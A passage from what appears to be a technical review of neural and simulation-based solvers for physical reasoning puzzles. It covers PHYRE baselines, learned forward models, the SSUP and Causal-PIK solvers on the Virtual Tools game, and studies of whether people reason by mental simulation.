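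A spread this wide can also distort comparisons between papers. *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks* (2020) introduced a later network that averages 42.2 over the ten folds but scores 50.9 on fold 0. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the fold 0 score when they compared their own networks with it in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*. In their survey, Melnik and colleagues then ranked the two by comparing Li and colleagues' 56 with the ten-fold average of 42, which makes Li and colleagues' lead look much larger than it was.

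### Learning during the test

The highest cross-template score in the 2019 results is 56.2, achieved by DQN-O, which is about 19 points above the ordinary DQN. DQN-O keeps learning from its attempts during testing. PHYRE's rules allow this, but it means the score measures something different from transfer.

DQN-O continues to train during the test, on every task it finishes. The test contains 100 tasks from each held-out template, so whatever the order, a task comes after 49.5 others from the same template on average. DQN-O may have made up to 100 attempts on each of those. Only the first task from each template, five out of 500, tests the network on a design it has never tried.

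The figure of 58.2 per cent solved within ten attempts should also be interpreted cautiously. Bakhtin and colleagues ran the online solvers once, with the full 100 attempts per task, and used that run to calculate the results for smaller numbers of attempts. They did this because a separate run for every number of attempts from 1 to 100 would have been impractical. DQN-O could therefore have learned from 100 attempts at each earlier task, even though this score counts only ten.

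If the extra training mainly teaches the network about new designs, it should help little when the designs are already familiar. The within-template results fit this, because updating during the test made the DQN slightly worse. When tested across templates, updating raises the score by between 2.4 points (fold 9) and 26.5 points (fold 7), but DQN-O does not reach the ordinary DQN's within-template level in any fold.

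Fast adaptation is useful in itself, and people also get better at a type of puzzle by trying several examples. Plotting the score against the number of tasks already attempted from the same template would separate adaptation from transfer, because the score on the first task from each template would reflect transfer alone. The paper reports only averages over all the test tasks. According to Melnik and colleagues, most later papers use the ordinary DQN for comparison, and its score of 36.8 is the better measure of what carries over to a new design.

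### Explaining the gap

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the DQN learns which regions of a picture tend to work for each design, such as the space above the left side of the green ball in the ledge puzzle. It does not need to represent that the extra ball falls, strikes the green one and pushes it to the right, because training only corrects its estimate of success. Knowing which regions work is enough to make that estimate accurate for familiar designs, but not for new ones.

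Ahmed and colleagues give an example that fits this account. They compared the placements a DQN rated highest in two tasks with a ramp. Its choices were good in one task, but in the other, where the ramp slanted the opposite way, it split its confidence between two separate groups of positions. Working out which way a ball would roll down the ramp would have given a reason to reject one group.

The DQN must be adjusting its placements to the picture, because it still scores 67.8 within two-ball templates, where tasks have fewer solutions in common. Shared solutions also make the within-template test easier, but they cannot be the main reason for the DQN's success.

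The DQN scores above chance on new templates, so the gap does not prove that the network learned no physics. There are at least three possible explanations for this score. The network may have learned the general preferences that MEM exploits without seeing the scene. It may instead rely on a simple visual cue. Li and colleagues suggest that the best position for the red ball should be close to the moving objects, where it can affect them, and this cue would help in almost any PHYRE scene while requiring very little physics. Or the network may have learned something reusable about contact and pushing. All three would raise the cross-template score, and the 2019 experiment has no test that distinguishes them.

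The way the DQN searches may also lower its score on new templates. It ranks placements without considering how similar they are, so if the first one fails, the next few may be almost identical and fail for the same reason. When Bakhtin and colleagues gave the solvers more candidates to rank, scores rose at first, then levelled off and sometimes fell, which they attributed to a lack of variety among the top choices. This repetition matters little on familiar templates, where the top-ranked region is usually right, but on new ones that region is more often wrong, and a solver can waste many attempts there even if its second-best region contains a solution.

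Networks that judge a placement from a still picture can score higher than 36.8. Reviewers of the PHYRE paper had asked for more rigorous baselines, according to the summary published by NeurIPS, and later results support them. Li and colleagues used a vision transformer, an image network that divides a picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others. It had already been trained on other images, and they trained it further on PHYRE using only starting scenes and results. It scored 84.2 within templates and 56.3 across them. Their comparison figures come from fold 0, so the 56.3 should be compared with the DQN's 43.7 on that fold. The better image network thus gained about 13 points on unfamiliar templates without any information about motion. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar templates narrowed but was still 28 points.

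### Methods that failed and proposed remedies

Bakhtin and colleagues also tried other methods, including PPO and A2C, two widely used policy learners. A policy learner produces an action directly from the scene instead of ranking a list of candidates, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Neither did better than random placement, even after the researchers tried treating each coordinate separately and using continuous actions. They blame unstable training. Rare success probably contributed, since a policy learner that starts with random two-ball placements will fail more than 99 times in 100 and has little to reinforce. The DQN avoids this problem because its training batches are built to be half successes.

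The researchers were no more successful with contextual bandits, which choose one action in a given situation and learn from the reward. Most are designed for a small, fixed set of actions, but the one-ball tier has about a million. Versions based on Gaussian processes, which estimate unknown values from similar known ones, need a measure of similarity between scenes, and the researchers found this hard to define for pictures.

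To address these weaknesses, they suggest that future solvers deliberately vary their attempts. A solver could also choose the order of the test tasks, learning from easy ones before it tries harder ones. They also mention invariant causal prediction, a family of statistical methods for finding relationships that hold in every setting, because all PHYRE tasks obey the same physics however different they look.

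Another suggestion is to learn from watching failed attempts, which none of the five solvers does. This requires reasoning about what would have happened if the ball had been a little smaller or farther to the left. Parés-Morlans and colleagues later built a solver around this idea. It treats two placements as similar if a learned model predicts that they would push the objects in similar directions and by similar amounts. When one placement fails, the solver lowers its estimate of the chance that similar placements will succeed, even those far away in the picture.

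The remaining proposal was to give the DQN a forward model, which learns to predict a scene's next states from its present state, and use its predictions when scoring placements. Several groups pursued this idea within two years.

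## Adding a learned prediction of motion to the PHYRE solver

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups added a forward model to the PHYRE solver so that the solver could predict what a placement would do before using up an attempt. They could reasonably hope that this would help most on unfamiliar templates, because objects fall and collide according to the same laws in every template.

### Predicting a run and judging it

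Girdhar and colleagues, who worked in the laboratory that built PHYRE, compared several solvers of this kind in 2020. For each task, the solver goes through four steps:

1. It draws random placements, usually 1,000, and adds the red ball of each one to the starting scene.
2. The forward model predicts the scene one second later. The solver feeds that prediction back into the model to get the next second, and continues for up to ten seconds. The resulting sequence is called a rollout.
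3. A second network, the task-solution model, receives the starting scene and the rollout and estimates whether the placement solves the task.
4. The solver tries the placements in order, starting with the highest estimate.

If we write F for the forward model, C for the task-solution model and x₀ for the starting scene with the red ball in it, the calculation in simplified form is

x̂₁ = F(x₀), x̂₂ = F(x̂₁), …, x̂₁₀ = F(x̂₉)

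score = C(x₀, x̂₁, …, x̂₁₀)

The researchers gave C both the starting scene and the rollout so that it could rely on the starting scene when the rollout was poor.

The forward models were of two types. An object-based model receives a list of every object's type, position, size, colour and angle, and predicts the next list. A pixel-based model receives a picture of the scene and predicts the next picture. One pixel-based model cuts the picture into objects and moves and rotates each piece, while another, called Dec, redraws the whole picture.

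Before testing these models, Girdhar and colleagues replaced F with PHYRE's own simulator to test whether perfect prediction would be enough. Given about ten seconds of true motion, the task-solution models worked almost perfectly within templates. Models that took pictures as input did better than those that took lists of coordinates, especially on unfamiliar templates. The researchers suggest that contact is easier to recognise in a picture. With coordinates, a network has to compare the distance between two balls' centres with the sum of their radii, and the calculation is harder still for a ball and a tilted bar.

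### Gains on familiar templates only

Learned forward models helped much less. The best solver used Dec, trained jointly with the task-solution model. Within templates, a ten-second rollout raised its AUCCESS from 76.7 to 80.0, and the share of tasks solved within ten attempts from 80.7 to 84.1 per cent. Across templates, AUCCESS fell slightly from 40.7 to 40.3, and the share solved from 40.1 to 39.2 per cent. With or without the rollout, the solver beats the DQN's cross-template score of 36.8, so the rollout cannot explain that advantage.

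The gain on familiar templates seems to come from the predicted motion. When Girdhar and colleagues trained the same networks without penalising wrong predictions, a longer rollout brought no improvement, which rules out the extra layers as the cause. The gain also tended to be larger in templates with more objects (correlation 0.6). In a scene with few objects, the starting picture already contains most of the information a network needs.

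One of their examples shows why realistic predictions may still be useless. They trained a forward model on a single task template, then ran it on three slightly different placements in one of that template's tasks. Only some of the placements solved the task. The rollouts looked realistic but did not reliably reproduce the small differences that separated success from failure.

The most accurate forward models also did not make the best solvers. Girdhar and colleagues measured accuracy as the percentage of pixels that matched the simulator's. Models that tracked separate objects clearly beat Dec on this measure, yet Dec led to the highest AUCCESS. They point out that contact is easier to detect in pictures, and that Dec could be trained together with the task-solution model.

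The measure is probably part of the explanation. Their code blanks out everything that cannot move and then counts matching pixels over the whole frame, so empty space counts as agreement. A forward model that puts a small ball slightly to one side of the cup loses very little accuracy, although the task may depend on that difference. Dec, by contrast, smears an object across the picture when the object's position is uncertain, which lowers its accuracy in the middle of a run. But it predicts final positions better than the paths that lead to them, and PHYRE's goals depend mainly on where objects end up.

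### Tracking objects in the picture

In *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks*, Qi, Wang and colleagues combined the two types of model. Their region proposal interaction network, or RPIN, follows individual objects but extracts its information about them from the picture. It first turns the whole picture into a grid of features and then cuts out the region around each moving object, using boxes that mark where the objects are. For every object i, it then calculates

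eᵢ = A(O(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where xᵢ stands for the features of object i and the sum runs over all the other objects j. O covers what the object does on its own, R covers the effect of one object on another, and A combines them. RPIN uses the result eᵢ to predict the object's next features, and from those its position and shape. The same R applies to every pair, so RPIN can handle scenes with more objects than it trained on. In this it follows the interaction networks described earlier.

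RPIN treats ledges and ramps as background, so each region has to contain some information about its surroundings. It does, because RPIN processes the whole picture before cutting it into regions. A rival design cropped the objects first, which removed surroundings such as the ledge beneath a ball. Its prediction error on familiar templates was 60, compared with 1.3 for RPIN.

RPIN scored 85.2 within templates and 42.2 across them, better than the DQN in both tests. It trained on 2,000 placements per task, compared with the DQN's 100,000, but it learned from the motion in each run as well as the result.

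RPIN's cross-template lead over the DQN is less secure than the averages suggest. RPIN scores higher in eight of the ten folds, by up to 14 points, but loses by 6 points in fold 3 and 8 points in fold 9. Applying PHYRE's recommended Wilcoxon test to the published scores gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rollout, because RPIN has a different image network and receives the object boxes. Its lead over Girdhar and colleagues' network without a rollout is only 1.5 points.

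RPIN's predictions became less accurate further into a rollout. On familiar templates in fold 0, its average squared error was 1.3 over the first five seconds, the length of the runs it had trained on, and 11.1 over the next five. Over all ten seconds, the average was 6.2 on familiar templates and about 50% higher, at 9.2, on unfamiliar ones. What RPIN had learned about motion therefore carried over to a fair extent, but its AUCCESS on the same fold fell from 85.5 on familiar templates to 50.9 on unfamiliar ones.

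### How small errors grow

Errors in a rollout accumulate because each prediction starts from the one before. An illustration with invented numbers makes the effect clear. Suppose a forward model adds an error of half a pixel in every one-second step, and any error already present grows by half during the step. The error after n steps is

eₙ = 1.5 eₙ₋₁ + 0.5, which gives eₙ = 1.5ⁿ − 1

| Seconds predicted | Error in pixels if old errors stay the same size | Error in pixels if old errors grow by half |
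|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 56.7 |

After ten seconds, the error in the last column is more than a fifth of the width of a PHYRE scene. A better forward model helps little, because one that adds half as much error per step reaches the same total less than two seconds later.

Old errors grow mainly because of collisions. Suppose a red ball hits a green one in open space, and both have a radius of 10 pixels. If the model has placed the red ball one pixel too far to the side, the line between their centres tilts by about a twentieth of a radian, or three degrees. Without friction, the green ball moves along that line, and after 60 pixels it is three pixels from its true position. A single collision has tripled the error, and a typical PHYRE solution needs several collisions.

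Some events shrink errors instead. A ball that enters a cup slightly off-centre still ends up at the bottom. Qualitative reasoning uses such events, as when FROB inferred that a ball in a well was trapped without calculating its path. A forward model that predicts one exact future gets no special benefit from them, and its prediction doesn't show when a near miss makes the outcome uncertain.

Training a forward model on its own predictions can reduce the problem. Many forward models train only on true scenes, so they never learn to continue from their own slightly wrong predictions. *SlotFormer* (Wu, Dvornik and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on Physion, a set of simulated scenes with questions about whether two objects will touch. Adding predicted motion improved the answers by 1.9 percentage points when the forward model had trained on its own predictions, but by only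 0.2 when it had trained on true scenes.

### Learning from motion without predicting it

Ahmed and colleagues avoided rollouts at test time. Their "dynamics-aware" DQN still scores a placement from the starting scene, but it is trained with a second objective based on how the objects moved. This objective is meant to make the network represent two placements similarly if they lead to similar motion, even when the balls start far apart.

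In the first version, the network estimates how similar two runs of the same task are. The simulator supplies the correct answer. If d is the distance between an object's positions in the two runs at a given moment, the similarity at that moment is

q = 1 − min(d, α)/α

where α is the largest possible distance in the scene. The researchers average q over all objects and moments. The second version does not need the objects' positions. The network turns the starting scene into a list of numbers, does the same for a few frames from a random point in the run, and learns to match each start with its own run rather than with the other runs in the training batch.

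The table compares these solvers with the earlier ones on one-ball tasks. All the scores are AUCCESS averages over ten folds.

| Solver | Rollout at test time | Within-template | Cross-template |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2019) | No | 77.6 | 36.8 |
| Girdhar and colleagues, without rollout | No | 76.7 | 40.7 |
| Girdhar and colleagues, with rollout | Yes | 80.0 | 40.3 |
| RPIN | Yes | 85.2 | 42.2 |
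| Ahmed and colleagues, similarity of runs | No | 85.0 | 38.6 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, matching starts to runs | No | 86.2 | 41.9 |

The second version matched RPIN in both tests without predicting any frames at test time. Learning about motion therefore helps on familiar templates even when it only shapes how the network represents the starting scene. The benefit on unfamiliar templates is doubtful. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the same network with and without the similarity task, the task raised the within-template score but not the cross-template score. Similarly, in the two-ball tier, the second version raised the DQN's within-template score from 67.8 to 77.6 but its cross-template score only from 23.2 to 24.3.

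Part of the rise above 36.8 might come from how the solvers represent the red ball's placement. The original DQN and Ahmed and colleagues' first version both receive it as numbers. The three solvers that score above 40 with or without a rollout all draw the ball into the scene before the network processes it. The network can then relate the ball to nearby objects in the same way as it relates any two objects. None of these papers tests this explanation across templates, but it would account for the scores without assuming that the networks had learned any more physics.

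### Replacing the predictions with true motion

Poor cross-template scores could come from the forward model or from the network that classifies its output. Li and colleagues separated the two by using the same classifier, a video network called TimeSformer, and changing the frames it received. In one condition, which they called learning from intuition, it received only the starting scene. In others, which they called learning from dynamics, it also received later frames at one-second intervals. These were either true frames from the simulator or predictions from PredRNN, a network that predicts video frames.

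| Frames given to the judge | Within-template AUCCESS | Cross-template AUCCESS |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scene only | 73.5 | 46.0 |
| Starting scene and three predicted frames, networks trained together | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| Starting scene and three predicted frames, networks trained separately | 64.9 | 44.3 |
| Starting scene and three true frames | 86.8 | 73.8 |
| Starting scene and seven true frames | about 95 | about 95 |

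On unfamiliar templates, adding three true frames raised the score by almost 28 points, while adding three predicted frames barely changed it. The same kind of network judged the attempts in both cases, so most of the error comes from the predictions. With enough true frames, that network did about as well on unfamiliar templates as on familiar ones.

The result with three true frames is more informative than the result with seven. Seven frames cover seven seconds of the run, and in many tasks the judge then only has to detect that the green object is resting against its target, which looks much the same in every template. A goal requires three seconds of contact, so hardly any run can have met it within three frames, and the judge still has to predict the rest. It does this fairly well on unfamiliar templates. The hardest part to transfer seems to be predicting the first few seconds, when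 the red ball falls and the first collisions happen.

The two ways of training with predicted frames failed for different reasons. When the networks trained separately, PredRNN's error on familiar templates was less than a tenth of its error under joint training, but the solver did worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on frames that were wrong in important details. When the networks trained together, PredRNN learned hardly any motion, and the scores stayed close to those for the starting scene alone, apparently because the judge had learned to ignore the predictions. Even when trained separately, PredRNN had seven times as much error on unfamiliar templates as on familiar ones.

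These experiments used one forward model, which worked with raw pixels and had no information about objects, so a better model's predictions might help the solver. Li and colleagues also did not establish how accurate a forward model must be to help. They suggest testing this by adding controlled amounts of noise to the true frames.

### The highest cross-template score

The best cross-template score that Melnik and colleagues list, 56, comes from the vision transformer described earlier, which has no forward model. Li and colleagues don't describe any updating of the network during the test, so its score, unlike DQN-O's, reflects only what it had learned beforehand.

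Li and colleagues list a score of 52.6 for Girdhar and colleagues' solver, far above its average of 40.3 over ten folds. The higher score probably comes from fold 0, like the RPIN score they list for comparison.

| Solver | Predicts motion | Learns during the test | Cross-template AUCCESS, fold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | No | 43.7 |
| RPIN | Yes | No | 50.9 |
| Girdhar and colleagues, with rollout | Yes | No | 52.6 |
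| BEiT (image transformer) | No | No | 54.1 |
| Swin (image transformer) | No | No | 54.9 |
| ViT (image transformer) | No | No | 56.3 |
| DQN-O | No | Yes | 68.6 |

On this fold, the vision transformer scores about four points higher than the better of the two forward-model solvers. Li and colleagues conclude that judging the starting scene is the simpler and more effective method, but their results support a narrower claim. TimeSformer with only the starting scene scored 46.0 on unfamiliar templates, ten points below the vision transformer, although neither network had any information about later motion. The choice of image network and its pretraining data evidently matter a great deal, and RPIN had no such pretraining. The fair test of prediction is to compare TimeSformer with and without predicted frames, and that difference was less than half a point.

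RPIN's 42.2 remains the highest average over all ten folds among these fixed networks. If the vision transformer's lead over RPIN on fold 0 held on the other nine folds, it would average about 48.

### Forward models after 2022

Most later work has used PHYRE to test forward models without testing whether they can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Wu and colleagues' SlotFormer learns, without labels or boxes, to divide a picture into slots, one for each object, and then predicts how the slots change. It scored 82.0 within templates, compared with 80.7 for a judge given only the slots of the starting scene. Wu and colleagues did not run the cross-template test. In *DDLP* (2023), Daniel and Tamar represented objects as sets of moving particles, but according to Melnik and colleagues, they measured only how well the model predicted PHYRE videos.

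*Transformers and slot encoding for sample efficient physical world modelling* (Petri, Asprino and Gangemi, 2024) used a similar approach, with separate networks for predicting the next state and correcting it against the video. The model was given the first five frames of a run and predicted the rest, and a classifier then predicted from the result whether the run would succeed. The task did not involve choosing a placement, and all the templates were familiar. The five frames cover roughly the first four seconds, so the simulator had already supplied the part of the run that Li and colleagues' results suggest is hardest to predict. *Inter-environmental world modeling for continuous and compositional dynamics* (2025) used PHYRE only for a preliminary check of whether a model trained on one frame per second could fill in the frames between.

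More recent solvers predict a compressed description of the scene, called a latent state, and researchers have tested them on tasks outside PHYRE. Two of the tasks in *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) resemble PHYRE's because the solver makes a single strike or throw. The solver extracts a summary of the scene's physics from a few example interactions, then predicts the results of many candidate actions, keeps those that end nearest the goal, and samples new candidates around them. *PhyLatent* (2026) raised average planning success on four control tasks from 79.9 to 86.5 per cent. On one of them, Reacher, the latent states captured the current scene better but planning did not improve. Similarly, more accurate pixel predictions had not produced better PHYRE solvers in 2020.

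Lange and colleagues tried to avoid predicting motion one step at a time. Their diffusion model starts with random noise in place of the objects' paths and gradually refines all the time steps together. It can therefore take both a starting scene and a desired ending, and fill in a position for the red ball that connects them. The researchers measured only the error in the predicted paths and did not submit placements to PHYRE.

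Collisions caused errors even without a chain of predictions. On a template with three balls, the median error was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the mean was 0.153 because many runs had large errors. Errors were more likely in runs with more interactions. When the researchers asked for paths longer or shorter than those in training, objects sometimes passed through each other or began to fall upwards. A simple rule about support or solidity would exclude these qualitative mistakes.

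Lange and colleagues then trained one model on all 25 templates, and its errors differed widely between templates. They had expected the model to learn about collisions once and apply that knowledge everywhere, because the scenes contain only a few types of object and a collision involves only the objects that touch. They suspect that the model uses the positions of all the objects at once, and that PHYRE has too few arrangements for it to learn which ones matter, so it can treat a collision as a feature of one particular layout. They had already found that they needed to shift whole scenes at random during training to get any generalisation beyond the training runs. More varied arrangements might help further, but they knew of no benchmark with enough variety to test this.

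## Solvers that are given a physics engine: the Virtual Tools game

Li and colleagues' PHYRE network benefited far more from true frames of motion than from predicted ones on unfamiliar templates. A solver with its own simulator could produce true frames for any placement it considered. PHYRE's designers discourage this, but researchers at MIT gave a physics engine to the solver they built for a similar game, Virtual Tools. Such solvers show what remains difficult when a solver doesn't have to learn the physics.

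### One tool, one placement

*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) introduced the Virtual Tools game to study how people improvise with objects, for example by using a rock to drive in a tent stake. Each level is a two-dimensional scene in which the player must get a red object into a green area. The player picks one of three tools, places it once and watches the scene run under gravity. If the red object misses, the player can reset the scene and try again.

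As in PHYRE, the player acts once per attempt, but the tools differ in shape as well as size. In one level, a participant discovered after several failures that a tool could hook around a blocking ledge and launch the ball. Parés-Morlans and colleagues count 1,080,000 possible actions, since each of the three tools can be placed at any of 600 × 600 positions.

Allen and colleagues designed 30 levels around ideas such as launching, blocking and supporting. They used 20 in their first experiment and kept the other ten for a second. Twelve of the first 20 form six matched pairs, in which the two levels differ only in a small detail of the scene or the goal. A player who responds only to the general look of a level will treat both levels in a pair the same way.

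Ninety-four people recruited online each played 14 levels, including one from each of six matched pairs. They could give up on a level after two minutes. On average, they solved 81 per cent of the levels and made 4.5 attempts per level. More than two thirds of them failed the hardest level, while everyone solved the easiest. In every matched pair, one level took more attempts than the other. In four of the pairs, people's first placements also differed between the two levels, so they had noticed the detail that distinguished the levels and acted on it before seeing any result.

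People seem to find this game easier than PHYRE. Parés-Morlans and colleagues report that people's AUCCESS over ten attempts is about 53 on Virtual Tools and 36.6 on PHYRE's one-ball tier. The two groups played under different conditions, but the difference fits the aim of Allen and colleagues, who wanted puzzles that could be solved without precise knowledge of the dynamics. Some PHYRE solutions fail if shifted by more than half a pixel.

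### Sample, simulate, update

The solver is called SSUP, for "Sample, Simulate, Update". Allen and colleagues built it as a model of how people play, and it works as follows:

1. **Sample.** SSUP picks one of the movable objects at random and proposes a position above or below it, within a strip slightly wider than the object. It picks the tool at random.
2. **Simulate.** It runs the proposed placement four times in a physics engine that adds random noise to the direction and force of each collision.
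3. **Act.** If the average result is good enough, SSUP makes the placement in the real game. If five proposals have all fallen short, it uses the best of them.
4. **Update.** After each simulated or real result, it adjusts a probability distribution over positions for each tool. Most later proposals come from this distribution, and a few still come from the original rule in step 1.

SSUP measures how good a result is by how much difference the tool made. If d̄ is the closest the red object comes to the green area, averaged over the four runs, and d₀ is the closest it would come with no tool at all, the score is

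r = 1 − d̄/d₀

Suppose the ball would get no closer than 100 pixels to the goal by itself, so d₀ is 100, and the four simulated runs with the tool bring it within 10, 20, 20 and 70 pixels. The average is 30, so the score is 1 − 30/100 = 0.7. Dividing by d₀ keeps SSUP's score from including progress the ball would have made without the tool.

SSUP simulates at most about 20 runs before each attempt, not counting some samples at the start of the level. The DQN on PHYRE trained on about 200 million. SSUP needs so few because it uses the engine to test a handful of placements in the current level, and does not need to learn anything general from them.

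On the first 20 levels, SSUP averaged 4.24 attempts and people averaged 4.48. The levels that took people many attempts generally took SSUP many too (correlation 0.71), and the correlation for how often each level was solved was higher still (0.86). SSUP and people sometimes used different methods. In a level where the player has to tip a ball out of a container, SSUP quickly found that placing a tool underneath would work, but many people tried to tip the container from above, which is harder.

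### What the engine contributes

Allen and colleagues removed the parts of SSUP one at a time. Without the engine, it tried placements that had no chance of working. Without the object-based rule for proposing placements, it searched in the wrong areas. Without updating, it failed to move towards promising areas. Each removal made the solver significantly less like people, as measured by how the share of solved levels grew with each attempt, and the reduced versions typically needed more attempts.

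They also trained a DQN on 4,500 randomly generated levels and let it use SSUP's updating method during the test. It did worst of all the serious alternatives, solving levels at a rate barely above chance. This solver differs from SSUP without its engine only in using the DQN's learned proposals instead of the object-based rule, so the lack of an engine cannot be the whole reason for its failure. The rule, which is to place the tool above or below something that can move, was more useful than what the network had learned.

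That advice is itself explicit, qualitative physical knowledge, because it amounts to saying that a tool has to touch something to have an effect. The engine can evaluate a placement in any level without training, and the advice reduces the number of placements it has to evaluate. The DQN result is weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because Allen and colleagues describe their experiments with such learners as preliminary, and a DQN did clearly better than chance on PHYRE, even on new templates.

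In the second experiment, 50 new participants played the ten remaining levels, six of which required new strategies such as balancing or breaking objects. Allen and colleagues left SSUP's settings unchanged. Its solution rates across levels correlated with people's at 0.95. Removing either of the parts that contained physical knowledge, the engine or the object-based rule, again made the fit worse. Removing the updating step made no reliable difference (p = 0.055).

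SSUP's success on new levels is less surprising given that, according to Melnik and colleagues, it runs the game's own physics engine with some added noise. Each new level is a new arrangement of objects under physical laws that SSUP already has. Allen and colleagues tested a version that also learned the objects' densities, friction and elasticity from observation, but it did about as well as SSUP without this learning. They expect such learning to matter when an object is abnormally heavy or glued down. Without it, SSUP would keep simulating a glued block as if it could move, and could learn from failed attempts only to try somewhere else.

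Even with a correct physics engine, SSUP usually fails on some levels, and Allen and colleagues describe two. In the first, one tool fits exactly into a hole in the scene. Many people notice this quickly, but SSUP can't detect it without simulating a placement there, and it solves the level only 10 per cent of the time. In the second, the player must use a catapult to throw an object over a barrier so that it hits a ball on the other side. Most throws fall short, so SSUP's score favours knocking a different ball towards the goal, which gets close but never succeeds. SSUP solves this level 8 per cent of the time. A person can work backwards from the goal and set out first to get something over the barrier, but a simulator that only runs forwards doesn't produce this kind of qualitative plan.

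### Whether people reason by simulation

SSUP's close fit to human behaviour seems to support the wider theory that people predict physical events by running something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. On this view, someone judging a tower of blocks imagines several slightly different versions of it and simulates what happens to each. If eight out of ten fall, the person estimates an 80 per cent chance that the tower will fall.

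Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, argued that the theory is too weak, because people can answer many questions that simulation answers very inefficiently or not at all, and too strong, because people make large, systematic errors that a physics engine would not make. They concluded that simulation is at most a small part of a larger system.

*Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the argument, discusses an experiment in which people watched a ball bouncing around a table and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation matched most of their answers. But in some layouts every possible path reached the same target first, and people answered much earlier than the simulation predicted. They had apparently seen that the path did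 not matter, which is the same way FROB reasoned about the ball in the well.

Davis and colleagues also point out that people's errors depend on the question. People did very badly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum's bob after the string is cut, and many got even its general shape wrong. They were much more accurate when asked to place a bucket to catch the bob. If a single engine produced both answers, they should be about equally accurate.

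In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) looked for judgements that no simulation should produce. Their first experiment showed 100 people an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of fallen blocks. One picture showed the real result, and the other three were impossible, for example because they had too few blocks. An engine keeps track of every block, so anyone who had simulated the fall should have been able to reject the impossible pictures. People answered only 6.33 of 14 questions correctly on average, where guessing would give 3.5. Even when each wrong picture lacked three of the ten blocks, they chose the right one only 69 per cent of the time.

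In the second experiment, 60 people watched the start of clips in which a red and a blue object each followed a predictable course, such as a series of ramps, and said which would reach the ground first. On average, they were right on 4.77 of 12 clips, fewer than the six expected from guessing. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues had chosen the clips to mislead, often by making the slower finisher look further ahead, so the result is weak evidence of how often people go wrong in everyday life. It is still hard for the theory to explain, because a simulation moves both objects forward in time together and should not reverse a clear order of events.

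In the third experiment, another 60 people watched a cannonball fly towards a falling pink sphere and estimated the chances of two outcomes:

- The sphere ends up on the grass.
- The cannonball hits the sphere, and then the sphere ends up on the grass.

The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Someone who counted the results of imagined runs could never find the second outcome in more runs than the first. Yet people rated the second outcome 7.3 percentage points more likely on average. Their errors were larger when they said they had solved the problem by simulation or visualisation.

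That last finding fits the reply by Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*. They propose that people save effort by simulating only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. Someone asked only about the sphere might leave out the cannonball, but include it when a question mentions the collision. The two estimates would then come from different simulations and need not be consistent. They built a model of this kind and report an excellent fit to the error in the third experiment.

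Partial simulation might also explain why people overlook missing blocks, if they imagine only part of the tower. It less easily explains how they could see at once that a ball must reach one target first. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) combines simulation with mental shortcuts, because simulation alone does not fully explain what people do in demanding or unfamiliar conditions. This seems the most plausible account at present. If it is right, a network that simulated physics perfectly would still lack some of what helps people solve new puzzles.

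If people have an adjustable physics engine in their heads, they should also be able to change its gravity. In *Reasoning decline during aging under familiar and unfamiliar physics*, Dexter, Grandchamp des Raux and Ossmy (2025) showed 79 adults scenes from Virtual Tools with a tool already in place and asked whether it would work. Gravity was normal, halved or doubled, and an on-screen label gave its level. Participants were about as accurate with altered gravity as with normal gravity.

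This is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems. If every object starts at rest and only gravity and contact forces act, changing the strength of gravity changes how fast objects move but not the paths they take. A participant who ignored the label would therefore have done nearly as well as one who used it. Sideways gravity, or objects that were already moving, would make a harder test.

### Putting physics into the search

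Causal-PIK, a solver built by Parés-Morlans and colleagues, keeps SSUP's noisy engine but learns from failures differently. SSUP treats placements that are close together as about equally promising, which is often wrong because neighbouring placements can push an object in opposite directions. Causal-PIK instead compares placements by their predicted effects.

For placements a and b, let vₐ and v_b be the predicted changes in an object's state just after the first contact, and let θ be the angle between them. The similarity for that object is

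s = max(0, cos θ / (1 + | |vₐ| − |v_b| |))

If m is the average of s over all the movable objects, the overall similarity is

k = m · e^(m − 1)

The similarity k ranges from 0, for two placements that push everything in opposite directions, to 1, for two with identical effects. The exponential lowers intermediate values, so an average of 0.5 gives a similarity of only 0.30. Causal-PIK uses k in Bayesian optimisation, a search method that estimates the value of untried actions from the results of similar ones. After each attempt, it compares 500 sampled placements, simulates the five most promising in the noisy engine and tries the best.

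The predicted effects come from RPIN, the learned forward model described earlier. Causal-PIK runs it for only 20 time steps, which usually cover one collision, so it avoids most of the error that builds up over a long rollout.

The table shows AUCCESS over ten attempts for Virtual Tools and over 100 attempts for one-ball PHYRE tasks from unfamiliar templates.

| Solver | Virtual Tools | PHYRE, cross-template |
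|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 | 13.0 |
| DQN | 25 | 36.8 |
| Causal-PIK, similarity based on distance | 42 | 27.7 |
| SSUP | 58 | not tested |
| Causal-PIK | 65 | 41.6 |
| People | 53 | not tested over 100 attempts |

Replacing distance with predicted effects adds 23 points on Virtual Tools and 14 on PHYRE. The engine helps little when the search that uses it is poor. On PHYRE, the distance-based version scores nine points below the DQN, which has no engine, although the DQN has the advantage of choosing from a fixed list of 10,000 placements.

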